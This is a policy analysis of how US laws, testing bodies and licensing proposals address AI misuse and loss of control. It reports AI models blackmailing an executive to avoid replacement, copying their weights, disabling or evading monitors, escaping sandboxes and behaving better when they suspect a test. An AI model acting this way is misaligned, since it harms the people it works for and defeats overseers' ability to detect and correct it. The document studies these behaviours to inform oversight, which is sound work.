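It would be better to base reporting deadlines on how serious an incident is than to wait for injuries. A developer could have 72 hours to report any case in which a model reached an outside system, copied its own weights or disabled monitoring, and could list minor events in its quarterly summary. Officials would still see if small evasions were becoming more common, which might be the earliest warning of a tendency that will matter more in the next model.

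### Who is protected as a whistleblower

Staff can report some of what companies leave out of their own reports, which matters most for loss of control. Misuse usually harms people outside the company, and the police sometimes investigate it. But if an unreleased agent disables its monitoring and the company doesn't disclose it, the company's employees and contractors may be the only people who know.

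A company can dismiss whistleblowers or hold them to contracts that forbid them to talk. In 2024 journalists revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

The table compares California's protections with those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025.

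| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology |
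| Whom they may tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or their managers |
| Main remedies | A court order against the employer, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer who maintains the company's servers might be the first to see an agent copying itself, but she would not be covered because safety isn't her job. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the California State Assembly. The final law leaves them out, though companies often hire contractors to attack their models or review the models' answers. These contractors may well know that a safeguard against misuse doesn't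 work.

SB 53 gives the employees it does cover fairly strong protection. It bans contracts that would prevent a protected disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action against them, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

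The federal bill would protect more people, but Congress has not passed it. Obernolte, who sponsored the House version, put a whistleblower section based on it into the Great American AI Act draft in June 2026. FRONTIER, which he introduced seven weeks later, has no such section. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is slightly overstated, since an employee could report a critical safety incident through the confidential channel for the public. But that channel isn't meant for other violations, such as a company ignoring its own safety framework, and nothing in the bill would stop the employer from firing her afterwards.

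### A breach of law, or a danger?

Whistleblower laws can protect people who report lawbreaking, people who report a danger, or both. The choice matters for loss of control because a company can lose control of a model without breaking any rule.

Suppose a server engineer sees that an unreleased agent has copied itself onto machines it had no permission to use. The copies are all inside the company and nobody is hurt. Her managers record the event as a configuration error, and she tells the state attorney general. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a breach of law, whatever her job. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to report a harmless loss of control, so there may be no breach to report and she may have no protection, even though the public would probably want to know what she saw.

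The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer better protection. Its provision on dangers would cover an employee who reported to a federal regulator what she reasonably believed was her employer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

The June draft is weaker on this point. According to DLA Piper, it protects contractors as well as employees, but only when they disclose violations of federal law or regulations concerning AI. The protection therefore depends on what those rules require. If Congress combined the draft's whistleblower section with FRONTIER's broad definition of an incident, the engineer would be protected, because failing to report even a harmless loss of control would be a violation. But the draft's reporting and audit duties would expire after three years. After that, failing to meet them would no longer be a violation that staff could be protected for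 disclosing.

A misuse case fits the existing laws more easily. If an employee on the abuse team finds that the company has kept a valuable customer who is trying to make a pathogen, the danger is specific and her job probably qualifies her for protection under SB 53. She would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic.

Whistleblower protections are much harder to apply to a slow loss of control. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July expressed a general concern about automated AI development. An employee who told a regulator that her company was gradually handing its research over to AI might struggle to name a "specific" danger or a broken rule, even though her account could be the best evidence available. Legislators could cover her by protecting good-faith disclosures to the government about any serious weakness in a developer's oversight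 of its models.

### Trade secrets

Companies worry that whistleblower laws will let angry employees give away valuable research. Both laws compared here limit this risk by specifying who may receive a disclosure, so neither protects an employee who posts the company's training methods online or gives them to a journalist. Employees must also have reasonable grounds for what they report, so an ordinary disagreement about research priorities would not qualify.

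Confidential disclosure to officials threatens a company less than disclosure to a competitor. But an agency that collects the secrets of every leading AI developer would be an obvious target for spies, and so would each state attorney general who received copies. FRONTIER allows the Under Secretary to write rules for sending reports to the states securely, but it would be safer to require those rules.

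Federal trade secrets law gives people, including contractors, immunity when they disclose a secret to the government in confidence, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A contractor who revealed technical details to warn officials that an AI system had escaped could still face a trade secrets claim if the escape broke no law. A new AI whistleblower law would need to extend the immunity to reports of danger.

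## Does government testing look for more than help to attackers?

Incident reports and whistleblowers mostly tell officials about trouble that has already started. Testing can reveal a danger earlier, but only if testers look for it. American government testing grew out of worries about hacking and weapons, but a model could refuse every request from a terrorist and still break into another company's computers while doing an ordinary task.

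### Four kinds of test

| Test | Question it answers | Risk it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Can the model do something dangerous? | Both |
| Strength of safeguards | Can a user get past the refusals and filters? | Misuse |
| Propensity | Does the model misbehave when it has the chance? | Loss of control |
| Adequacy of oversight | Would the company notice and stop a model that misbehaved? | Loss of control |

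One type of capability test, the uplift study, mainly concerns misuse, because it measures the model's help to people.

To test safeguards, evaluators play the attacker and record how long they need to get a harmful answer. In propensity tests, they put the model in a situation where misbehaving would help it reach a goal and count how often it misbehaves.

Oversight tests assume that a model is inclined to misbehave. Evaluators tell the model to do something forbidden, such as leaving a sandbox, and see whether the monitoring catches the attempt. These tests have some value against misuse, since a monitor that catches a disobedient agent may also catch one that an attacker has hijacked.

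### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people with little expertise and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task with the same time and the same access to the internet, but only one may use the AI model. The uplift is

U = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. Some studies report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead.

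*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners tried laboratory tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

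The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (growing living cells in dishes), 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and by the time the results came out in 2026, companies had released better models. A regulator that relied on such trials would always be judging an old model. Agreed methods might at least make the results easier to compare. In November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published a draft guide to uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The draft is open for comment until 22 February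 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term official American documents now use for AI.

### How a propensity test works

In a propensity test, which has no human subjects, evaluators write a scenario, give the model a goal and some tools, and add an opportunity to do something wrong. They run the scenario many times, because a model may behave differently each time, and report the share of runs in which it misbehaved.

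In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models worked as email assistants at a fictional company. Each model learned from the company's messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Nobody told the model to use this information. Over 100 runs, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time.

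The test shows that models from three companies would do something seriously harmful without being asked, which an uplift study could not have revealed. The percentages don't predict how often an AI office assistant will blackmail anyone, because the researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement and because the models are now more than a year old.

### Why a passed propensity test proves less than a measured capability

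Breaking into a realistic test network proves that a model has the skill to do so, whereas behaving well in a propensity test shows only that the model behaved well during that test.

Part of the problem is that rare misbehaviour takes many test runs to rule out. If a model behaves well in all *n* runs of a test, evaluators can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates of misbehaviour above about 3/*n*. A model that misbehaved at that rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing every run. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. A company that runs a million agent tasks a day might consider that many runs worthwhile, but a government laboratory with a few weeks' access might not manage them.

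Repeating a test more times doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real. When the UK's AISI replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. They could have attacked less because they had better values or because they were better at guessing when they were being tested.

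Evaluators have tried to separate the two by reading the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. This method is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also says other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

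Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model that recognises a test might underperform. But evaluators can train the model on the task, give it better tools or allow more attempts, and any success shows that it has the capability. They have no equivalent way to draw out a propensity that the model doesn't show. Regulators should still want propensity tests, because a failed one is valuable evidence. But they shouldn't let a pass replace restrictions on what an agent can access, or tests of whether the company would catch it misbehaving.

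### What CAISI looks for

By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to NIST's page of the same name, the center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, and "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

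The mandate doesn't name loss of control. The words "such as" mean it could cover it, and after the summer's break-ins an official could reasonably call the risk demonstrable. The mandate also requires the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in the systems of America's adversaries, so this instruction doesn't cover an American model that deceives its own developer.

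CAISI's published assessments in 2026 also focus on foreign models. NIST's list of its work includes reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese open-weight models. In June, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) overstated the pause in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The GLM-5.3 assessment came out after August, and new guidance followed in October.

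CAISI does test American models, but most of the results aren't public. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, alongside renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that also brings in experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Outsiders can't tell whether any of this work measures propensity. CAISI has published a research post on agents that cheat in evaluations, so its staff are at least aware of the problem.

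The October guidance deals with loss of control directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition covers development and evaluation as well as use, and doesn't require harm to an outsider. The ten practices include limiting each agent's access to what its task needs, watching for channels through which it could copy its weights, and testing oversight by attacking the company's own control measures to see whether they hold.

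But the guidance is voluntary, and companies do their own testing under it. It recommends working with independent evaluators but doesn't specify what they should measure. Its definition also excludes an agent that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a website, because the agent was "instructed". A company might therefore have to find out who caused an event before classifying it, although most of the precautions would be the same either way.

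CAISI hasn't published a test of whether any American model is inclined to escape.

### The British comparison

AISI shows that a government body can run all four kinds of test. Its research agenda includes autonomous systems, control and alignment as well as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the expert time needed to get harmful biological answers rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The July replays tested propensity, and the December report included a test of oversight. In that test, models were told to escape weak simulated sandboxes. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only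 their actions.

Money is part of the explanation. CAISI has less than $15 million a year and roughly 30 staff, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same article notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI might have reported some privately, but it has also had less influence than AISI.

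Neither body can compel a developer to cooperate or to act on its findings. Testing also has hazards, as AISI's July test showed, so testers who look for loss of control need containment at least as good as a developer's.

### The August framework and the Joint Commitment

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure in the executive order on AI and security that President Trump signed in June 2026. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

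The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test of hacking skill, even though the announcement came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. Hacking skill matters for both misuse and loss of control, but a test of it doesn't measure how likely a model is to use that skill. A check in the last 30 days before release would also have come too late to prevent several of the summer's break-ins.

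Keeping some of the benchmark secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on it. But secrecy makes outside review more important, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, is broader in scope but relies on a weaker tester. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, which covers what the models tend to do as well as what they can do. They also promised independent audits and a board committee to review progress. The White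 House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

In early December the companies accepted deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

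The auditors will be in place a month before the standards, so at first they will have little to audit against, unless they help write the standards, in which case they would be checking their own work. The companies also choose the auditors. An auditor who finds that a company's agents are badly monitored can tell the board, but the commitment gives the government no power to act on the finding.

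### Before internal use, or only before release?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, before the incidents of 2026. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The dangers to be examined include loss of control, scheming (when a model deceives the people who supervise it), and use by hostile states and terrorists. The bill's scope is therefore wider than CAISI's mandate.

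The bill would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part in the testing, but its definition of deployment covers access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to internal use. The Energy Department could request code, data and weights, and a cooperative company might hand them over early. But a company that held out could use the model internally for a year before the ban on release gave it any reason to comply.

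FRONTIER's July text relies on IVOs to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and other precautions are good enough. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's summary, an IVO would have access to unredacted records "at any time". Since the framework must cover decisions about internal use, an IVO could examine an agent used only inside the company. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order.

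However, the bill doesn't require the IVO to test each model before the company starts using it. An IVO could read the company's own results, find its procedures adequate and never run a propensity test. The bill also sets an odd benchmark, accepting precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its agent to cure several diseases could use that to defend rather poor monitoring. Weighing benefits against risks in this way may be tolerable for a medicine, whose risks fall mostly on the patients who benefit, but an AI model's escape can also harm people who never use it.

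The SAFE AI draft would start testing earliest, before internal use, and would place government evaluators inside the companies. They could notice that an agent had acquired new tools since its last test, while evaluators at a laboratory in Washington would know this only if someone told them. The United States already does something similar in nuclear power, where federal inspectors work full time at the plants. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for years may come to see things as the engineers do, so the agency would need to rotate them.

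It would also need far more people. If CAISI sent its entire staff of about 30 to the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment, each company would get about five people, and nobody would be left to analyse the results.

| Scheme | Who examines the model | Test before internal use? | Test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | No | Yes |
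| Joint Commitment | An auditor the company hires | No date set | No date set |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Not required | Yes |
| FRONTIER, July text | An IVO the company hires | Continuing review, no required test | Continuing review, no required test |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Yes |

### Private verifiers or state testers?

Supporters of IVOs think the government can't build the necessary expertise fast enough. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped devise the idea, makes this argument in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Asked why Congress shouldn't simply pay CAISI to run the tests, she answers that "the tests don't exist yet". A few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the best independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. A legal requirement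 to hire verifiers would bring money and talent into the field.

King, a research fellow at FAI, adds that competition would reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one known to be slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a biased or careless verifier. FRONTIER would also have each IVO send its six-monthly assessment to the developer and the government at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the government sees them.

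But a developer has reasons to prefer a lenient verifier as well as a competent one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose products they rated, and many of the highest ratings turned out to be worthless. Leniency would be especially hard to detect in judgements about loss of control, because people might not learn that a verifier had judged a model's propensities too generously until the model had escaped. King expects some verifiers to come from the major AI companies. They would know where to look for problems, but some might hope to work at those companies again, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

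FRONTIER requires Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the IVOs are, but a report may come too late for models that a weak verifier has already approved. A simpler safeguard would be for the Under Secretary to assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a common fund, so that a verifier wouldn't lose its client by being strict. This would reduce the competition that King values, but verifiers could still compete for the government's approval.

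State testers depend on politicians, though not on developers for income. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to suit the industry, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). A private verifier with several clients might find it easier to publish bad news than an official whose superiors want a model on sale.

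The Federation of American Scientists proposes a middle course for the August framework. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities, and they don't rely on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work.

Secure facilities matter more for testing misuse than for testing loss of control. A tester may need classified knowledge that no start-up should hold to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. Private groups and AI companies have much of the expertise on deceptive or disobedient models, and most of it isn't secret. Congress could therefore reserve weapons tests for the federal government and license private verifiers to study propensity and oversight, with government evaluators repeating a sample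 of their tests. King supports part of this arrangement, since he wants CAISI to supply shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. CAISI would first have to develop methods for testing propensity that are as thorough as the ones it has drafted for uplift.

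## Would licensing AI developers guard against both risks?

Testing alone doesn't keep a dangerous model off the market. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on sale. But as King & Spalding point out, the developer wouldn't need the government's approval or have to fix anything the agency found. A licensing law instead forbids an activity until the developer convinces the state to allow it.

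Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose testers spend a month on a new agent and can't tell whether it would try to escape. The agent goes on sale if the government must justify a ban, but not if the developer must justify a licence. Evidence about loss of control is usually thinner than evidence about misuse, so moving the burden to developers makes more difference for loss of control. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI draft, argued in the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs that companies should "show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

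### Licences to train, use, release and operate

"Wide use" is only one of the points at which a state could demand a licence.

| Licence | What a developer can't do without it | Effect on misuse of a product | Effect on loss of control inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Start a large training run | Indirect, since there is no model to test yet | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Internal use | Put the finished model to work inside the company | Small | Direct |
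| Release | Sell the model or publish its weights | Direct | Too late |
| Company | Develop frontier models at all | Indirect, through security and staff | Indirect, through security and staff |

A release licence could have protected the hospitals from the man with the grudge. An examiner who found that the model wrote working attack programs for beginners could have refused approval until the developer fixed the problem. The licence would not have stopped the unreleased agent's attack, because its developer never applied to release it.

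A strict release licence might even make loss of control a little more likely. A company can use a model internally while officials review it, and can keep using it that way for as long as it likes if the model fails. Models that officials considered too dangerous to sell would then be running inside the company, where they have the most access to code and computing power.

An internal-use licence would apply at the right time but is harder to draft. Testing is a kind of use, and several of the summer's break-ins happened during tests, so the law would have to allow testing only in a properly sealed environment. Requiring a new application for every retrained version would also be unworkable, so the licence could instead cover a set of permissions. A company would apply again when it wanted to give an agent internet access or let it launch training runs, whichever version it was using.

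When a company applies for a licence to train a model, officials can judge only its plans. They can require secure weights and a containment plan before training starts, but they can't measure the propensities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A licence for the company itself, like a bank's charter, covers everything the holder does, including models below the compute threshold, and the state can revoke it. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, so a company licence works best alongside a licence for internal use.

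### Earlier proposals

Licensing was briefly popular in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape, so the idea included loss of control early on. In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, as well as models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Congress enacted neither proposal.

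The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 kept the power to block a model's release, but only for weapons and cyber threats. An official could have blocked a model for helping people make nerve gas, but not for trying to disable its monitoring.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 named loss of control but asked less of developers. They would have to take part in testing but not pass it, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill left the decision on licensing for later. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of superintelligence. The U.S. Senate text also asks for options to prevent or manage superintelligence,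 "including potential nationalization", which would go much further than licensing.

### MONITOR and SAFE AI

The current proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Proposal | Before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | The NSA gets 21 days' access | The developer may release |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | The government may block certain models | The developer may release |
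| SAFE AI draft | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it | The developer may release a model that meets the standards |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | The developer may not release |

The Senate negotiators' plan would shift part of the burden of proof to developers without requiring a licence. The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, as Stan reported.

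MONITOR is the only one of the four that Hashim and colleagues describe as "a full-on licensing regime". It would rely on IVOs for the evaluations, and nobody could release an advanced model without approval. It is the strictest of the four against misuse of a new product. Like any release licence, it is weaker against loss of control, because the company may have been using the model for months before approval. Its sponsor, Schiff, seems aware of this problem. In September he praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", who could watch an unreleased agent, though that is different from having to authorise it.

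SAFE AI doesn't require approval in quite the same way, but its standards would bind developers. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but that power wouldn't help much if one of the draft's tests before internal use went badly. The standards would therefore have to state which tests a model must pass before the company's own staff may connect it to anything important.

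The draft also goes beyond individual models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. Both kinds of limit are hard to set well. A company learns how capable a model is only after training it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on Epoch AI's index, so if a rule allowed a rise of 5 points, the developer would discover the breach only after training the model.

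A company can count inputs such as training compute in advance, but a limit on inputs weakens as methods improve. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training compute each year. If better methods also doubled what the company got from each operation every year, its effective compute would grow fourfold a year. If AI researchers inside the company made methods improve six times as fast, so that this doubling happened every two months, effective compute would grow 2 × 2^6 = 128-fold in a year under the same limit. The limit would therefore constrain the company least when methods improve fastest, which is the case that most worries its supporters.

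This is why the draft's requirement of meaningful human oversight may matter more. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would have to define "meaningful". If one engineer approves 2,000 changes by AI agents in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each, but the company could still truthfully report that a human had approved them all. CAISI could set a minimum share of changes that someone must review properly, or reserve certain decisions for people, such as starting a training run or altering the monitoring.

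Regulators would also need to know how far companies had automated AI development. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group ARI that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. An agency would have trouble enforcing the oversight rule without that information, though a disclosure requirement isn't itself a licence.

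Timing is a problem for SAFE AI. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of these measures would start in December 2028.

### Approval without a licensing law

The Trump administration already has some influence over model releases. Its August framework formally allows developers to decline hacking tests, but in late July Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear whether the framework was "truly voluntary after all". In December, Hashim and colleagues described MONITOR's approval rule as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

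The legal basis for that approach is weak. A voluntary framework depends on the companies' consent, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of 4 December, starts from the premise that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. To forbid a release, the administration would probably have to apply a law beyond its original purpose. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supplies, to make developers report very large training runs, but this did not require them to get approval. Export controls can apply to model weights, and a January 2025 rule applied them to the most powerful closed models until the Trump administration dropped it that May. The rule restricted sending weights abroad, but it didn't stop a company from offering a model to Americans.

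Developers have reasons to cooperate anyway. The government is a large customer, and it can create problems for a company in many ways unrelated to AI safety.

Informal approval is quick, and officials alarmed by a model's escape could ask for changes without waiting for Congress. But it doesn't require officials to ask what a model does inside the company. A developer that believed officials had treated it unfairly might have no formal decision to challenge in court. The next administration could also drop the practice without telling anyone.

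### A licence is as broad as its criteria

Licensing can guard against both risks, because the state can refuse a licence for any reason the law allows, and refusal is useful whether the danger comes from a terrorist or from the model itself. In practice, which risks it covers depends on the approval criteria, and legislators can easily leave one out, as they did in the 2024 Act.

Naming both risks isn't enough either. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use if it posed a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". This covers misuse and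 loss of control, and the word "use" could extend the power to models the company uses internally.

But the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent. Officials might be able to show this for a model that gives working instructions for making a pathogen. They would struggle to do so for an agent that had twice disabled its monitoring but done no harm, because nobody could say whether or when it would do something worse. Although the draft named loss of control, officials could rarely prove in advance that such a risk met this standard.

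*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This may be too harsh, since the existing powers to do so are doubtful, but a court could well treat a narrow new power as a replacement for vague old ones. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

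The Future of Life Institute's model bill is broader. It would require independent testing before a system is "used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous systems. Its stated concerns include weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The coalition letter that ARI published in September similarly called for examination before both internal and external deployment, and for the government rather than the companies to set the standards.

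A license cannot reasonably depend on proof that a model will never misbehave, because no test can prove this. A regulator that applied such a requirement literally would refuse every application, and one that applied it loosely would soon accept a few hundred test runs without misbehavior as proof. It would be more workable to require developers to show, by testing their oversight, that the model couldn't do much damage if it turned out to be inclined to misbehave.

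### Should benefits count?

A licensing agency could borrow a benchmark from FRONTIER, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. FRONTIER itself isn't a licensing bill, and Hashim and colleagues note that it contains no binding federal safety standards. The idea behind the benchmark goes back to the June draft of a related bill, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists as defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

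In its simplest form, the benchmark approves a model if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if p is below 0.5%. An examiner who puts p at 0.1% expects a loss of $10 billion and approves it. A colleague who puts p at 2% expects a loss of $200 billion and refuses.

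Examiners have some evidence for estimating the risk of misuse, such as uplift studies and the record of past attacks. Informed people could easily differ on the risk of loss of control by much more than these two examiners do. Whoever chooses p then decides the case, and under FRONTIER the developer would make the first estimate.

The benchmark also compares the model with no model, but the useful comparison is often with a safer version of the same model. In the example, at p = 0.1%, suppose $100 million of extra monitoring would halve the risk. The monitoring would save an expected $5 billion, but the model passes the benchmark without it.

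Ignoring benefits altogether would be a mistake, because every useful model carries some risk, and a regulator that counted only harm would have no reason to approve anything. A better rule would require the developer to take every precaution whose benefits outweigh its burdens, and would cap catastrophic risk regardless of the model's benefits. Officials would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but a developer could no longer make up for poor monitoring by promising to cure diseases.

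### Large companies and open models

Many people suspected in 2023 that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because an application costs about the same whether the applicant is large or small. But training a model at the American compute threshold costs roughly $120 million to $560 million. If an application cost $5 million, it would add between 1% and 4% to that cost, which wouldn't deter many companies that could afford the training.

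Legislators have also tried to limit the rules to a few firms. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a supporter of FRONTIER praised its focus on a "handful of companies". FPF noted that the June draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A revenue test misses well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, so charging small firms a lower fee would be a safer way to help them.

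The effect on open-weight models is a more serious objection. A regulator can withdraw its approval of a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights, so a sensible examiner would want stronger evidence before approving an open model. Users can also strip out an open model's safeguards, so it might fail where an identical closed model would pass. Requiring a licence for release could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable American open models.

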